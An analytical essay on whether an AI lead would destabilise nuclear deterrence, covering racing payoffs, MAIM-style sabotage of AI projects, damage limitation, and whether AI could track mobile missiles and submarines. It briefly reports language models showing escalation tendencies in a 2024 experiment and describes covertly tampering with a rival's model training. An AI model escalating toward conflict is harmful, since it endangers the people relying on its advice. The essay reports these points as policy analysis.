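If a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm on any given day, an alarm should raise leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack that day from one in a thousand to about 50%, or from one in a hundred to about 91%. Leaders with a launch threshold of 99% would wait in both cases, but with a threshold of 80% they would launch in the second, even though the alarm might be a computer fault. These figures are also illustrative, but they show how a lead could raise the risk of a mistaken launch in two ways, by making the rival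 more suspicious and by making it less able to wait.

A weakness of the calculation is that Russia's gain from shooting first is unclear. American submarines would survive and could destroy Russia afterwards, so a Russian leader who cared only about saving his own country might find *V* small even if every Russian missile were vulnerable. He would have more reason to launch early if he thought he could destroy some American missiles on the ground, or if he mainly wanted to make sure that Russia retaliated. The ability to disarm Russia would raise *V* more straightforwardly for the United States, because firing first could save American cities if war were coming anyway. Russian leaders would know this, and American leaders would know that they knew it, so each side would have grounds to worry that the other was about to fire.

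Leaders also have more than two options. They can disperse their missiles, call the other side, back down, or wait for the first explosions. Even a threshold of 80% is far above the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day, so a lower threshold matters mostly in a severe crisis or after a false alarm.

### Racing against a nuclear rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the United States shouldn't race to build AGI before its competitors, even if AGI would give its owner the power to dominate the world. Racing would mean putting speed ahead of almost everything else. They list several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They think people have paid too little attention to nuclear instability.

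Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the familiar argument that AI might locate missiles and submarines. They add that swarms of drones could do enormous harm without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatened force to stop them. They also worry about AI advice in military decisions, and cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Models have changed a lot since then, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI advisers could instead make decisions more reliable. A race adds to these dangers because it leaves less time to negotiate or calm a crisis and raises tension between the countries involved.

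They use a table of payoffs to explain why racing looks attractive. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country gets more by racing whatever its rival does, but both get more if neither races than if both do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

To reflect the risks, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse but doesn't change the best move, because 1 is still more than the 0 a country gets if only its rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on two further claims, that a lone racer may not win as much as it hopes, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a country can't count on racing alone. They also mention that human extinction might be worse than domination by a rival, which could push the payoff when both race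 below 0, but they set this aside.

Nuclear deterrence affects these payoffs. A country gets 0 for staying out only if losing the race leaves it at the winner's mercy. If a working deterrent raised the value of staying out to 1.5, a country whose rival was determined to race would do better to stay out. A country can therefore tolerate coming second if its deterrent is secure, but has a reason to race harder if its deterrent is threatened.

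### Sabotage before the lead arrives

A state may pre-empt an attack it believes is imminent, but it may also start a preventive war because it fears becoming helpless in a few years and wants to act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher and usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

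Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar thinking about AI, but with the AI project itself as the target. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals would have a reason to do so whether or not the leader could control its AI, since a controlled AI would endanger them and an uncontrolled one would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this standoff already exists by default, and that states only need to recognise it.

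The sabotage could start with spying and get steadily more violent. Hackers or bribed insiders might secretly tamper with a model's training to make it perform poorly. If this failed, the rival could openly attack data centres' cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes would come later, though according to the paper they would probably be unnecessary, and the last step would be wider hostilities.

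The leading country would have trouble protecting itself. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from reaching a data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders, and rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the leading country valued. For these reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They say that satellites would detect the site and that China would not wait for the result.

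MAIM explains what rivals would want to do more convincingly than it shows that the outcome would be stable. A rival first has to know which project is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying is easy, because a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would expose the work of most AI companies. That might reveal how a company trains its models, but not necessarily whether the Pentagon could use the finished model to find submarines, and once the model is finished it is too late to sabotage its training. They also want rivals to permit inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services, but the same general-purpose model may serve both consumers and intelligence analysts.

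The paper also gives conflicting advice on secrecy. It recommends that every state make its readiness for sabotage well known, since a hidden threat deters nobody. But it also recommends cyberattacks because a victim could mistake them for ordinary training failures, which would limit the diplomatic damage. An attack that the victim doesn't notice may cause a delay, but the victim learns nothing from it about the danger of continuing.

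The leader might also retaliate against sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on how serious different attacks are, and to build data centres far from cities. This might spare civilians, but an American president could still treat a missile strike on a remote data centre as an act of war. China's nuclear weapons would be a large part of what restrained him. MAIM therefore depends on nuclear deterrence, and the paper presents it as an addition to mutual assured destruction, not a replacement. China would have the most reason to risk sabotage if it thought its deterrent was about to fail, but it would then also have the least protection against retaliation.

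A rival might prefer to steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can keep out the best-resourced state hackers. Theft would shorten the lead without destroying anything, so it might calm the rival. They also expect sabotage, and even missile strikes, if domination seems imminent. They treat this as one reason a big lead is hard to achieve. But they also list preventive war as a possible catastrophe, and an American lead could cause one while every deterrent still worked.

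### The case for damage limitation

Some American strategists would accept much of this and still want the lead. They support damage limitation, which means holding a rival's nuclear forces at risk to reduce the harm they could do, without expecting to destroy them all. Winter-Levy says it has long been American policy, though most academics who study deterrence oppose it.

The academics' view follows from the theory of mutual assured destruction. If an attack destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States, so it makes little difference who wins the exchange. On this view, threatening the weapons only frightens the state that owns them. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a president who had failed to prevent a war would surely want to limit how many Americans died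 in it.

Both sides seem to have a point, depending on the rival. Russia has about 1,796 deployed warheads. An attack that destroyed 90% of them would leave about 180, and one that destroyed 99% would leave about 18. China has about 620 warheads in total, most of them in storage. Even if it loaded them all, a 90% success rate would leave 62 and a 99% rate would leave about six. Missile defences might stop some of those six. An improvement in tracking that still left the United States badly exposed to Russian retaliation could therefore make a real difference against China. China has more to fear from such an improvement than Russia does, at least until it finishes expanding its arsenal.

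Damage limitation also has a purpose before any war begins. The United States promises to protect its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. An ally such as Japan has to ask whether an American president would risk Los Angeles to defend Tokyo. The promise would be easier to believe if the president could expect damage limitation to greatly reduce American deaths. If a rival believed the promise, it might never attack the ally. Supporters could add that allies who trust the promise have less need for nuclear weapons of their own.

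Critics of the policy can accept all of this and still object, because the promise to Japan becomes more credible only if China thinks the United States has become more willing to escalate. In the calculation above, that belief raises both China's estimate of *p* and its loss *V*. Damage limitation may therefore prevent some crises from starting while making the remaining ones more likely to end in nuclear war. Nobody knows which effect is larger. That depends on what leaders would count as unacceptable damage, which Winter-Levy describes as a political question, not a technological one.

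China would have difficulty relying on an American assurance that the United States only wanted to defend Japan, because states tend to plan against a rival's capabilities rather than its intentions. The satellites and warheads that would limit damage in a war over Japan could also be used to start one, and the two plans would look much the same to China. American intentions can also change at the next election, and China would need many years to build a new missile force in response.

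Friendly governments are an exception to this rule because they judge each other by their intentions. Britain has enough warheads on one submarine to destroy several American cities, and the United States doesn't build weapons to stop them. But an American lead would threaten the countries that trust the United States least.

### The monopoly of 1945–49

The United States once had a larger nuclear advantage than AI is likely to give it soon. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Winter-Levy cites the American decision not to attack the Soviet Union in those years as evidence that ethical, political and international norms can keep a state from using all the power it has.

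The case deserves some weight, because a government that felt free to attack would have had an obvious reason to do it then. But American leaders also had practical reasons to hold back. Their early arsenal was small, bombers had to deliver it, and the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe in response. Some of their apparent restraint may have been doubt about winning. The plans against China in the early 1960s are also ambiguous, because the United States seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme but decided not to.

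American restraint did not reassure the Soviet Union. Stalin's government built its own bomb as fast as it could, as a state would if it planned for what its rivals could do rather than what they intended. Russia and China probably would not rely on American goodwill today, since the Soviet Union did not, even though it had been an American ally until 1945.

A modern lead would also be more dangerous than the American monopoly in one respect, because both rivals now have nuclear arsenals. Before 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to launch, whether out of fear of losing them or because of a faulty warning system. The monopoly years therefore provide some evidence about how tempted an American president might be, but very little about how a nuclear-armed rival behaves when it thinks its weapons are becoming useless.

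### The argument for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that someone will have the most powerful AI and that it should be the democracies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the essay as a sequel to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the 2024 essay for the view that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first.

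In the 2026 essay, Amodei isn't confident that people could rely on nuclear deterrence to protect them from a country with far better AI. He thinks powerful AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also take over a country gradually through surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment to retaliate. Or it might send a swarm of drones and bet that its victim wouldn't start a nuclear war in response. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but considers the stakes too high to take the risk.

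He mainly worries about an autocracy, above all China, using AI against democracies, so he wants to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks that if a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies became predominant in AI, it could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their abuses. A lead of a few years would also give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic also holds that democracies must lead, because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone else. It says democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power.

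This is a serious answer to Goldstein and Salib. If AI is going to break nuclear deterrence whatever anyone does, it matters a great deal which government ends up without a rival. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent surveillance and repression might reasonably accept a few dangerous years to prevent that victory. Amodei also sees dangers from democracies and wants firm limits on how they use AI against their own citizens.

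But Amodei's doubts about deterrence apply equally to China. If American submarines might not protect the United States from Chinese AI, Chinese submarines and missile trucks might not protect China from American AI. Chinese leaders can also decide that the stakes are too high to take the risk. Amodei thinks that a country can only defend itself with AI about as good as the attacker's. If Chinese leaders agreed, they could not settle for the netting and decoys that Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect them to use, and would have to catch up or disrupt the American project. Amodei mentions in a footnote that differing assessments of the nuclear deterrent could be destabilising, which is close to the central problem with a large American lead.

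The stated aims of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would make it harder to reassure China. He supports using democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside, and he says that at some level the only way to answer autocratic threats is to match and outclass them militarily. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also describes AI models as tools of global and national strategic consequence, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how serious a threat they could be to computer security. Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, but he leads a major American AI company, and a Chinese planner could easily read his statements as evidence of hostile intent behind the capability.

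Others object to the strategy as a whole. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, takes the word "entente" from Amodei's name for the coalition in the title of *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences. The magazine Current Affairs criticizes the idea that the world divides neatly into good democracies and bad autocracies, and notes that Amodei would be handing this power to the American military under its present leaders. Who wins matters less if democracies can't be trusted to use their advantage well. Even if they can, China would have to believe it during the years before the lead was complete, when a frightened state might act.

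### Which dangers come from an American lead in particular

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks the next 15 years will be more dangerous whatever the United States does. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) attributes this to structural changes: new military technology, the return of nuclear weapons to great-power competition, and the spread of advanced technology to more countries. He also expects technological advantages to be short-lived, because rivals copy them or invent something better. This would make a lasting monopoly less likely, but it could mean a series of shorter scares.

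Many of the dangers in this section would follow from any country's lead. If China were ahead, the United States would have reason to sabotage Chinese data centres, build more warheads and put its forces on higher alert. Goldstein and Salib's example of giving more people launch authority is about the United States. Amodei's fears about submarines and warning satellites concern a Chinese lead. Faster conventional war would shorten decision time for whichever side was losing.

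An American lead would still threaten nuclear deterrents sooner than a Chinese one. The United States already has 1,770 deployed warheads, many accurate enough to destroy silos, so it mainly lacks the ability to find mobile targets. China would lack much more. To aim two warheads at each of the 400 American silo missiles, China would need 800, more than its entire stockpile, and the American submarines at sea would be untouched. Russia has enough warheads for the silos but would have the same problem with the submarines.

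The countries also hide their weapons differently. Russia and China rely partly on truck-mounted missiles, which are among the targets AI is most likely to help find, while American submarines can reach the open ocean directly. An equal improvement in everyone's sensors would therefore hurt Russia and China more, even if no country had an AI lead.

The United States has promised nuclear protection to dozens of allies, far more than Russia or China has, which gives it a reason to want damage limitation even when it has no plan to attack. It has also spent decades building the forces needed to carry it out. Those forces and the policy behind them give China grounds for concern about a growing American lead in AI that the United States would not yet have about a Chinese lead.

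## Whether AI could find mobile missiles

An AI lead would probably help the United States more against missile trucks than against any other hidden nuclear weapon, because sensors can already detect the trucks when they are in view. To destroy a truck that has left its garrison, the United States would have to collect images or radio signals from the area, recognise the truck among other vehicles and track it. It would then have to send the truck's position to a weapon that could arrive before the truck moved.

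In a search for mobile missiles, AI speeds up recognition most. It can also suggest where satellites should look next and predict which roads a launcher's driver is likely to take. But it can't photograph a road when no sensor is overhead, and it can't make an attacker's existing missiles fly faster.

The American military understood the problem long before the current AI boom. Stanley (2006), a study for the US Air Force's Air University, recommended persistent surveillance and a better ability to tell targets apart. It also recommended adding pre-emption to deterrence in military planning, which would be unlikely to reassure a country that relies on mobile launchers.

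### Recognising a launcher

*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an American research programme that trains software to search satellite images for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile. The software is meant to do this faster and more accurately than people can, and to help track the launchers in a crisis.

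Trucks greatly outnumber missile launchers, so even software that rarely mistakes one for the other could produce many false targets. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if there were a million other vehicles for each launcher, software that mistook only 0.01% of them for launchers would produce about 100 false targets for every real one. For China's 132 mobile launchers, that would mean about 13,200 false targets, more than seven times the number of warheads the United States has deployed. If better AI made a hundred times fewer mistakes, there would be only about 132 false targets, and the United States could check each one with another sensor or attack them all.

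Software can also report high confidence when it is wrong. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on images of a single missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Image recognition has improved a great deal since that result in 2021, so the 25% is a poor guide to current systems. The overconfidence is more worrying, because Russia and China could keep some covers and paint schemes hidden until a war, and no training data would include them.

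They could also try to fool the software. Researchers have made tiny changes to images that cause a program to mislabel them. The same changes often fool other programs too, so a defender might prepare them without access to the American system. But most of these experiments altered digital images. Altering a real truck so that it fools radar and cameras from many angles is harder, and Fetter and Sankaran note that neither the attack nor the defence is certain to succeed.

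### How far a launcher can get

Suppose a launcher drives at speed *v*, and *t* is the time since anyone last saw it. It must be somewhere inside a circle with an area of

π(*vt*)².

A launcher moving at 40 km/h that was last seen 30 minutes ago could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 km². After five minutes, the area is only about 35 km². The area grows with the square of the time, so cutting the time to one-sixth cuts the area to one thirty-sixth.

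The formula gives an upper bound, since roads bend and heavy trucks can't cross lakes or climb cliffs. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li Bin, 2007) put China's road network at about 1.7 million km, or about 0.18 km of road per square kilometre of land. At that density, the 1,260 km² circle would contain only about 220 km of road, though China has built many more roads since. Li also estimated from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31 missile weighs 55.7 tonnes when loaded, just under the 56.1 tonnes that Chinese rules allowed on standard roads. He suspected that China had made the missile smaller so that the launcher could use those roads, giving up some range and explosive power.

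The launcher can also keep moving after the attacker fires. Li assumes that a missile from an American submarine 4,000 km away would take 14 minutes to arrive. If analysts also needed 30 minutes to find the launcher in an image, it would have 44 minutes to move and could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,700 km². AI that read the image instantly would reduce this to about 270 km², which is still too big for one warhead to cover. The calculation assumes that the launcher is moving. If it is parked and its crew has no warning of the attack, it will still be there when the warhead arrives.

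An attacker could cover the whole area by firing several warheads at it, which strategists call a barrage. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a barrage would take several to a dozen warheads if the launcher is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or drive off them. A dozen for each Chinese launcher would use 1,584 of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed, leaving few for the silos. A dozen for each Russian launcher would take 2,376. At three dozen each, China's launchers alone would require 4,752 warheads, more than the American stockpile.

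Li's estimate was much worse for China, because its force was much smaller. He considered about 20 mobile missiles and concluded that, even if the launchers were already moving, the United States had enough warheads to destroy them all if it knew where they were when it attacked. However, he doubted that American radar satellites could find them if China took fairly simple countermeasures.

The United States could also update a weapon's aim during flight. It has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, partly because an enemy might interfere with the updates or even divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads can't manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. The United States would therefore need new weapons as well as new satellites. An AI lead might help design them, but the United States would still have to test and build them.

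### Watching a continent

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they have over land about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time. A large country's launchers would be spread over many places with different weather, so cameras alone couldn't follow them all.

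Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that a satellite collects as it moves, which gives it the resolution of a much larger antenna. It can image a parked truck, but its images are sharpest only when it concentrates on a small area. Another radar mode detects moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of their echoes. It can search a wider area, but it loses a truck that stops. To follow launchers as they move and stop, a country therefore has to switch between the two modes, and do so for every launcher at once.

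*The New Era of Counterforce*, by Lieber and Press, is more optimistic about such a search. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), it assumes that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft would help cover the gaps. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 16 km in 24 minutes, so the circle to search would cover about 800 km². Drones might be able to watch North Korea between satellite passes, but Russia or China could shoot them down much more easily.

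The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, studied a more ambitious system in 2007. Fetter and Sankaran summarise its findings. The most capable version had 21 large satellites and would have cost $66–95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time. In the mode that detects moving vehicles, it could have watched relatively fast ones 40–67% of the time under the most optimistic assumptions. Imaging an area 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites.

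Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, while each additional large satellite in the 2007 study would have cost about $1 billion. But each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much area, so the cost per unit of area has fallen by half at most. To match the 88 large satellites, the United States would need about 8,800 small ones, costing $44–88 billion before launch. A fleet of that size is no longer absurd, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 Starlink communication satellites working in orbit by April 2024. Small satellites can also be spread out to shorten the gaps between passes.

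Thomas MacDonald (2021) built a more complete model for his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He simulated different satellite constellations and calculated how uncertain each launcher's position would be and how many warheads an attacker would need to cover the area where it might be. He did this for a rival as strong as the United States and for a weaker one. In his simulations, tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total.

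If AI cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts, MacDonald's system would cost tens of billions of dollars, which the United States could easily afford. But MacDonald concluded that current or future systems were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles mainly because several countermeasures, cheap or already available, would defeat the radars.

The United States was some way from such a system in 2026. Pimpale wrote in June that the country was pursuing a constellation of radar satellites and would launch the first in 2028. It already has secret radar satellites, so outsiders can't know exactly how much it sees. The US Space Development Agency is also building large groups of small satellites for conventional war, and Russia and China may worry that the satellites could also guide a nuclear strike.

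### Moving when nobody is looking

An unsigned research proposal, published as the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), explains how a launcher can escape during even a short gap between satellites. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so the crew can work out when none will be overhead, drive during the gap, and hide before the next one arrives. The attacker knows roughly where the launcher was, but not which way it went, and its estimate of the launcher's position gets worse with every gap.

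During a 20-minute gap in satellite coverage, a launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel about 13 km, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 560 km². After three such gaps, the area grows to about 5,000 km², even if satellites watch the roads the rest of the time. The launcher needs somewhere to hide at each stop, which would reduce the number of possible locations. An attacker that knew every tunnel and shed in the area could concentrate on those.

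The attacker also has to follow the whole force for days or weeks, because it doesn't know when its leaders might want to strike. Suppose the United States followed all 132 Chinese launchers from their garrisons and had a 0.1% chance each hour of losing any given one. After a day, it would have only about a 4% chance of still tracking them all. If the hourly chance of losing each launcher were 0.01%, it would have about a 73% chance. These figures treat each loss as independent and assume that the United States never finds a launcher again, so they understate how well a good tracking system would do.

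The proposal tentatively concludes that the 21-satellite constellation would have left significant gaps and that small groups of radar satellites, including those in orbit when it was written, have little or no tracking ability. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) similarly criticizes earlier work, arguing that it implicitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. In his model, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect mobile missiles today, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

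These arguments are weaker if the attacker has enough satellites to leave no gaps in coverage, or if the launchers haven't left their garrisons. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites could spot preparations to disperse, which might tempt an attacker to strike before the launchers got away. AI would be well suited to this because it would only have to notice unusual activity at a limited number of known sites.

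### Hunts in Iraq and Iran

In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces hunted the mobile launchers that Iraq used to fire Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition diverted a significant share of its air missions to the search, but post-war analysts credited it with little or no success. Many of the attempts began only after a launch had revealed where the missile came from, which would be too late in a nuclear war.

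Israel appears to have done better against Iran in June 2025. By its own military's count, it destroyed or disabled about half of Iran's launchers during the 12-day war, though Iran was still firing missiles on the last day. The count doesn't separate launchers found with AI's help from those that pilots, drones or spies found without it, so it is weak evidence about what an AI lead would add.

The Iraqi case probably makes launchers look harder to find than they would be today, because the coalition had no large constellation of radar satellites and no modern software to analyse the images. The Iranian case probably makes them look easier to find than Russian or Chinese ones would be, because Israeli aircraft could fly over much of western Iran. Russia and China are far larger than Iran and have much stronger air defences. Israel and the coalition could also spend days or weeks searching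 and keep fighting if they missed some launchers, but if the United States destroyed half of Russia's mobile launchers, the other 99 could still fire nuclear missiles.

### Measures and countermeasures

Every way of hiding a launcher invites a response, and most of the responses have weaknesses of their own.

| What the defender does | How the attacker could respond | Weakness of the response |
|---|---|---|
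| Builds dummy launchers | Compare radar, camera and radio data, or attack the dummies too | Dummies can move and transmit, and attacking them uses up warheads |
| Parks under netting or trees | Use radar, and catch launchers as they enter or leave | Some covers absorb or block radar, and crews can move during gaps |
| Hides in tunnels | Watch the entrances, or bomb them shut | The attacker must know every tunnel and every exit |
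| Disguises launchers as ordinary trucks | Follow trucks from the garrison, and look for escorts or unusual radio signals | One missed departure can lose the launcher among other traffic |
| Jams the radar | Find the jammer from its own signal, and look from other satellites | The defender can also jam places where there are no launchers |
| Attacks the satellites | Use many small satellites and launch replacements | Launchers can move before the replacements arrive |

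In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile small enough to fit in a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated truck. Fetter and Sankaran say that no one could have distinguished these vehicles from the hundreds of thousands of similar ones on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite images. Better AI wouldn't have helped if the images showed no difference between them.

Combining sensors makes mobile missiles harder to hide. Netting that fools a camera may not fool radar, and a dummy launcher that fools both may be exposed because it emits no radio signals. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that launchers will increasingly have to defeat several kinds of sensor at once, which is much more complicated than waiting for bad weather. But it adds that systems that combine sensors depend heavily on data networks and satellite links, which a defender can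 also attack.

Radio is a particular problem for the crews because satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing the signals that several of them receive. Forecast International's *Discretion Assured* (2022) describes how Russian launchers would hide in remote forests, possibly thousands of kilometres from their commanders, and depend on long-distance communications for the order to fire. A crew can protect itself by listening without transmitting, or by sending very short bursts. Fetter and Sankaran also think it would be fairly cheap to deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, and that AI could make their messages hard to tell from genuine traffic. Because fake messages cost much less than fake trucks, Geist's argument that AI helps deception as well as detection seems particularly convincing here.

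Attacking satellites could also help protect the launchers, but it would work less well against a large constellation than against a few big satellites. SpaceX puts about 60 Starlink satellites into orbit with one rocket, so the United States might replace losses quickly. A defender would also have to attack before it knew whether war was coming, and the United States might take that attack as the first move in a nuclear war. Jamming is less drastic and easier to stop if the crisis passes.

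In his longer post, Pimpale acknowledges that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but he thinks satellites and AI could still locate most of the dispersed launchers. If "most" meant 90%, about 13 Chinese launchers and 20 Russian ones would escape detection, so his plan also needs missile defences that can stop the missiles they fire. His view is closer to MacDonald's than it seems, because MacDonald asks whether an attacker could track the whole force, while Pimpale would settle for a large part of it.

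The American armed forces don't seem to assume that mobile missiles are easy to hide. Wermeling's *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the US Army's and Marine Corps' mobile missile launchers would survive against China. Those units would have to operate near the fighting, whereas China can keep its nuclear launchers deep inside its own territory. Still, Chinese officers have at least as much reason to worry about American surveillance as American officers have to worry about China's. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding such missiles.

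### How much would have to survive

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how much of China's force would have survived a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. In every case, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. China seems to have thought that even a small chance of retaliation would deter an attack, and it cared more about keeping political control of its weapons than about making sure they survived.

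On this view, American tracking could improve greatly without undermining deterrence, as long as the United States could never be sure that it had found every missile. In a summary of his work from a year earlier, Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. But his model shows that the 2010 level was weak by Western standards, so it might deter only a cautious American leader.

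Wu's results also describe a much smaller force than China has now. China's newer silos and extra launchers suggest that it no longer wants to rely so heavily on luck.

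## Whether AI could make submarines detectable

Missile submarines are harder to find than missile trucks because seawater, which conducts electricity, absorbs nearly all radio waves, including radar, within a short distance of the surface. Even the very low frequencies that navies use to send orders penetrate only tens of metres. Sound carries much further, sometimes for hundreds of kilometres.

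But changes in temperature and depth bend sound in the sea, and the seabed absorbs or scatters it. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites measurements off Hainan, a Chinese island with a submarine base, where a small change in direction altered the loss of sound by 20–30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Modern submarines are often no louder than this background noise. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other.

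Tom Stefanick, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects missile submarines to remain survivable for at least 20 years. Pimpale thinks a country with a big enough AI lead could build a system to find them in two to four years. They disagree about which sensors would work and whether the attacker could keep following a submarine after finding it.

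### Sonar

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to detect noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American microphone arrays could detect a submarine near the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap between Japanese islands through which Chinese submarines can reach the Pacific. An array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine from 1–6 km away, and a much longer array on the seabed could detect it from 5–63 km away. For a fast submarine, the ranges rose to as much as 49 km for the towed array and 90 km for the seabed array, but a missile submarine on patrol rarely needs to move fast.

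AI could extend these ranges by recognising fainter sounds. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the technologies that might expose submarines and found that this was the only one likely to improve detection. He expects the improvement to be incremental. One reason may be that, in open water, the intensity of sound falls with the square of the distance. Software that could recognise a sound half as intense would therefore extend the range by only about 41%. To reach ten times as far, it would have to recognise a sound one-hundredth as intense.

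AI might also combine many weak signals. If the noise in each recording is independent, adding up *N* recordings raises the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of √*N*. For a signal one-tenth the size of the noise, it would take about 900 recordings to reach three times the noise. If quieter machinery halved the signal, it would take 3,600. The submarine moves between recordings, so the software has to test many possible courses. AI could do this faster than older programs, but the sensors would have to send raw data instead of short reports to a central computer, and sending that much data under water is difficult.

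More sensitive software also raises more false alarms, which are as much of a problem in the search for submarines as in the search for missile trucks. Searching a large area of sea requires thousands or millions of decisions an hour. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that when false alarms become too dense, tracking software can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power.

Active sonar sends out a sound pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the best low-frequency systems at 50–100 km. In the shallow Yellow Sea, a higher-frequency sonar may reach only 3.5–5 km. The submarine's crew can usually detect the sonar before its operators detect the submarine, and turn away, because the pulse reaches the crew before the echo returns to the operators. Climate change may also help submarines, because *Climate Change and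 Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas shorten the range of sonar in most of the areas it studied.

### Wakes, lasers and magnetic fields

A moving submarine disturbs the water, and the disturbance can reach the surface. Pimpale claims that even a slow submarine hundreds of metres down produces a wake that aircraft or satellites can detect. Published research doesn't support this for a missile submarine on patrol. Peng Liu and Ya-Qiu Jin simulated radar images of submarine wakes in 2017 and found that radar could identify a wake under the right conditions. But the chance of identifying one fell dramatically if the submarine was slow or deep, if the wind was strong, or if the radar's distance was large relative to its speed. Stefanick, who quotes their study, sees no evidence that satellite radar could reliably detect slow, deep submarines without many false alarms.

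The distance matters because synthetic aperture radar works out where an echo came from partly by its frequency, which moving water changes. The error in position is the water's speed towards the radar, multiplied by the radar's distance and divided by the radar's speed. For a satellite 700 km away moving at 7 km/s, water moving towards it at half a metre per second appears 50 m from its true position. Ordinary waves moving in different directions can therefore smear out a faint wake.

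Pimpale points out that wakes are easier to detect in shallow water, and expects this to expose Russian and Chinese submarines near their coasts. But their patrol areas range in depth from less than 50 m to several thousand metres, and radar can't detect a wake under sea ice.

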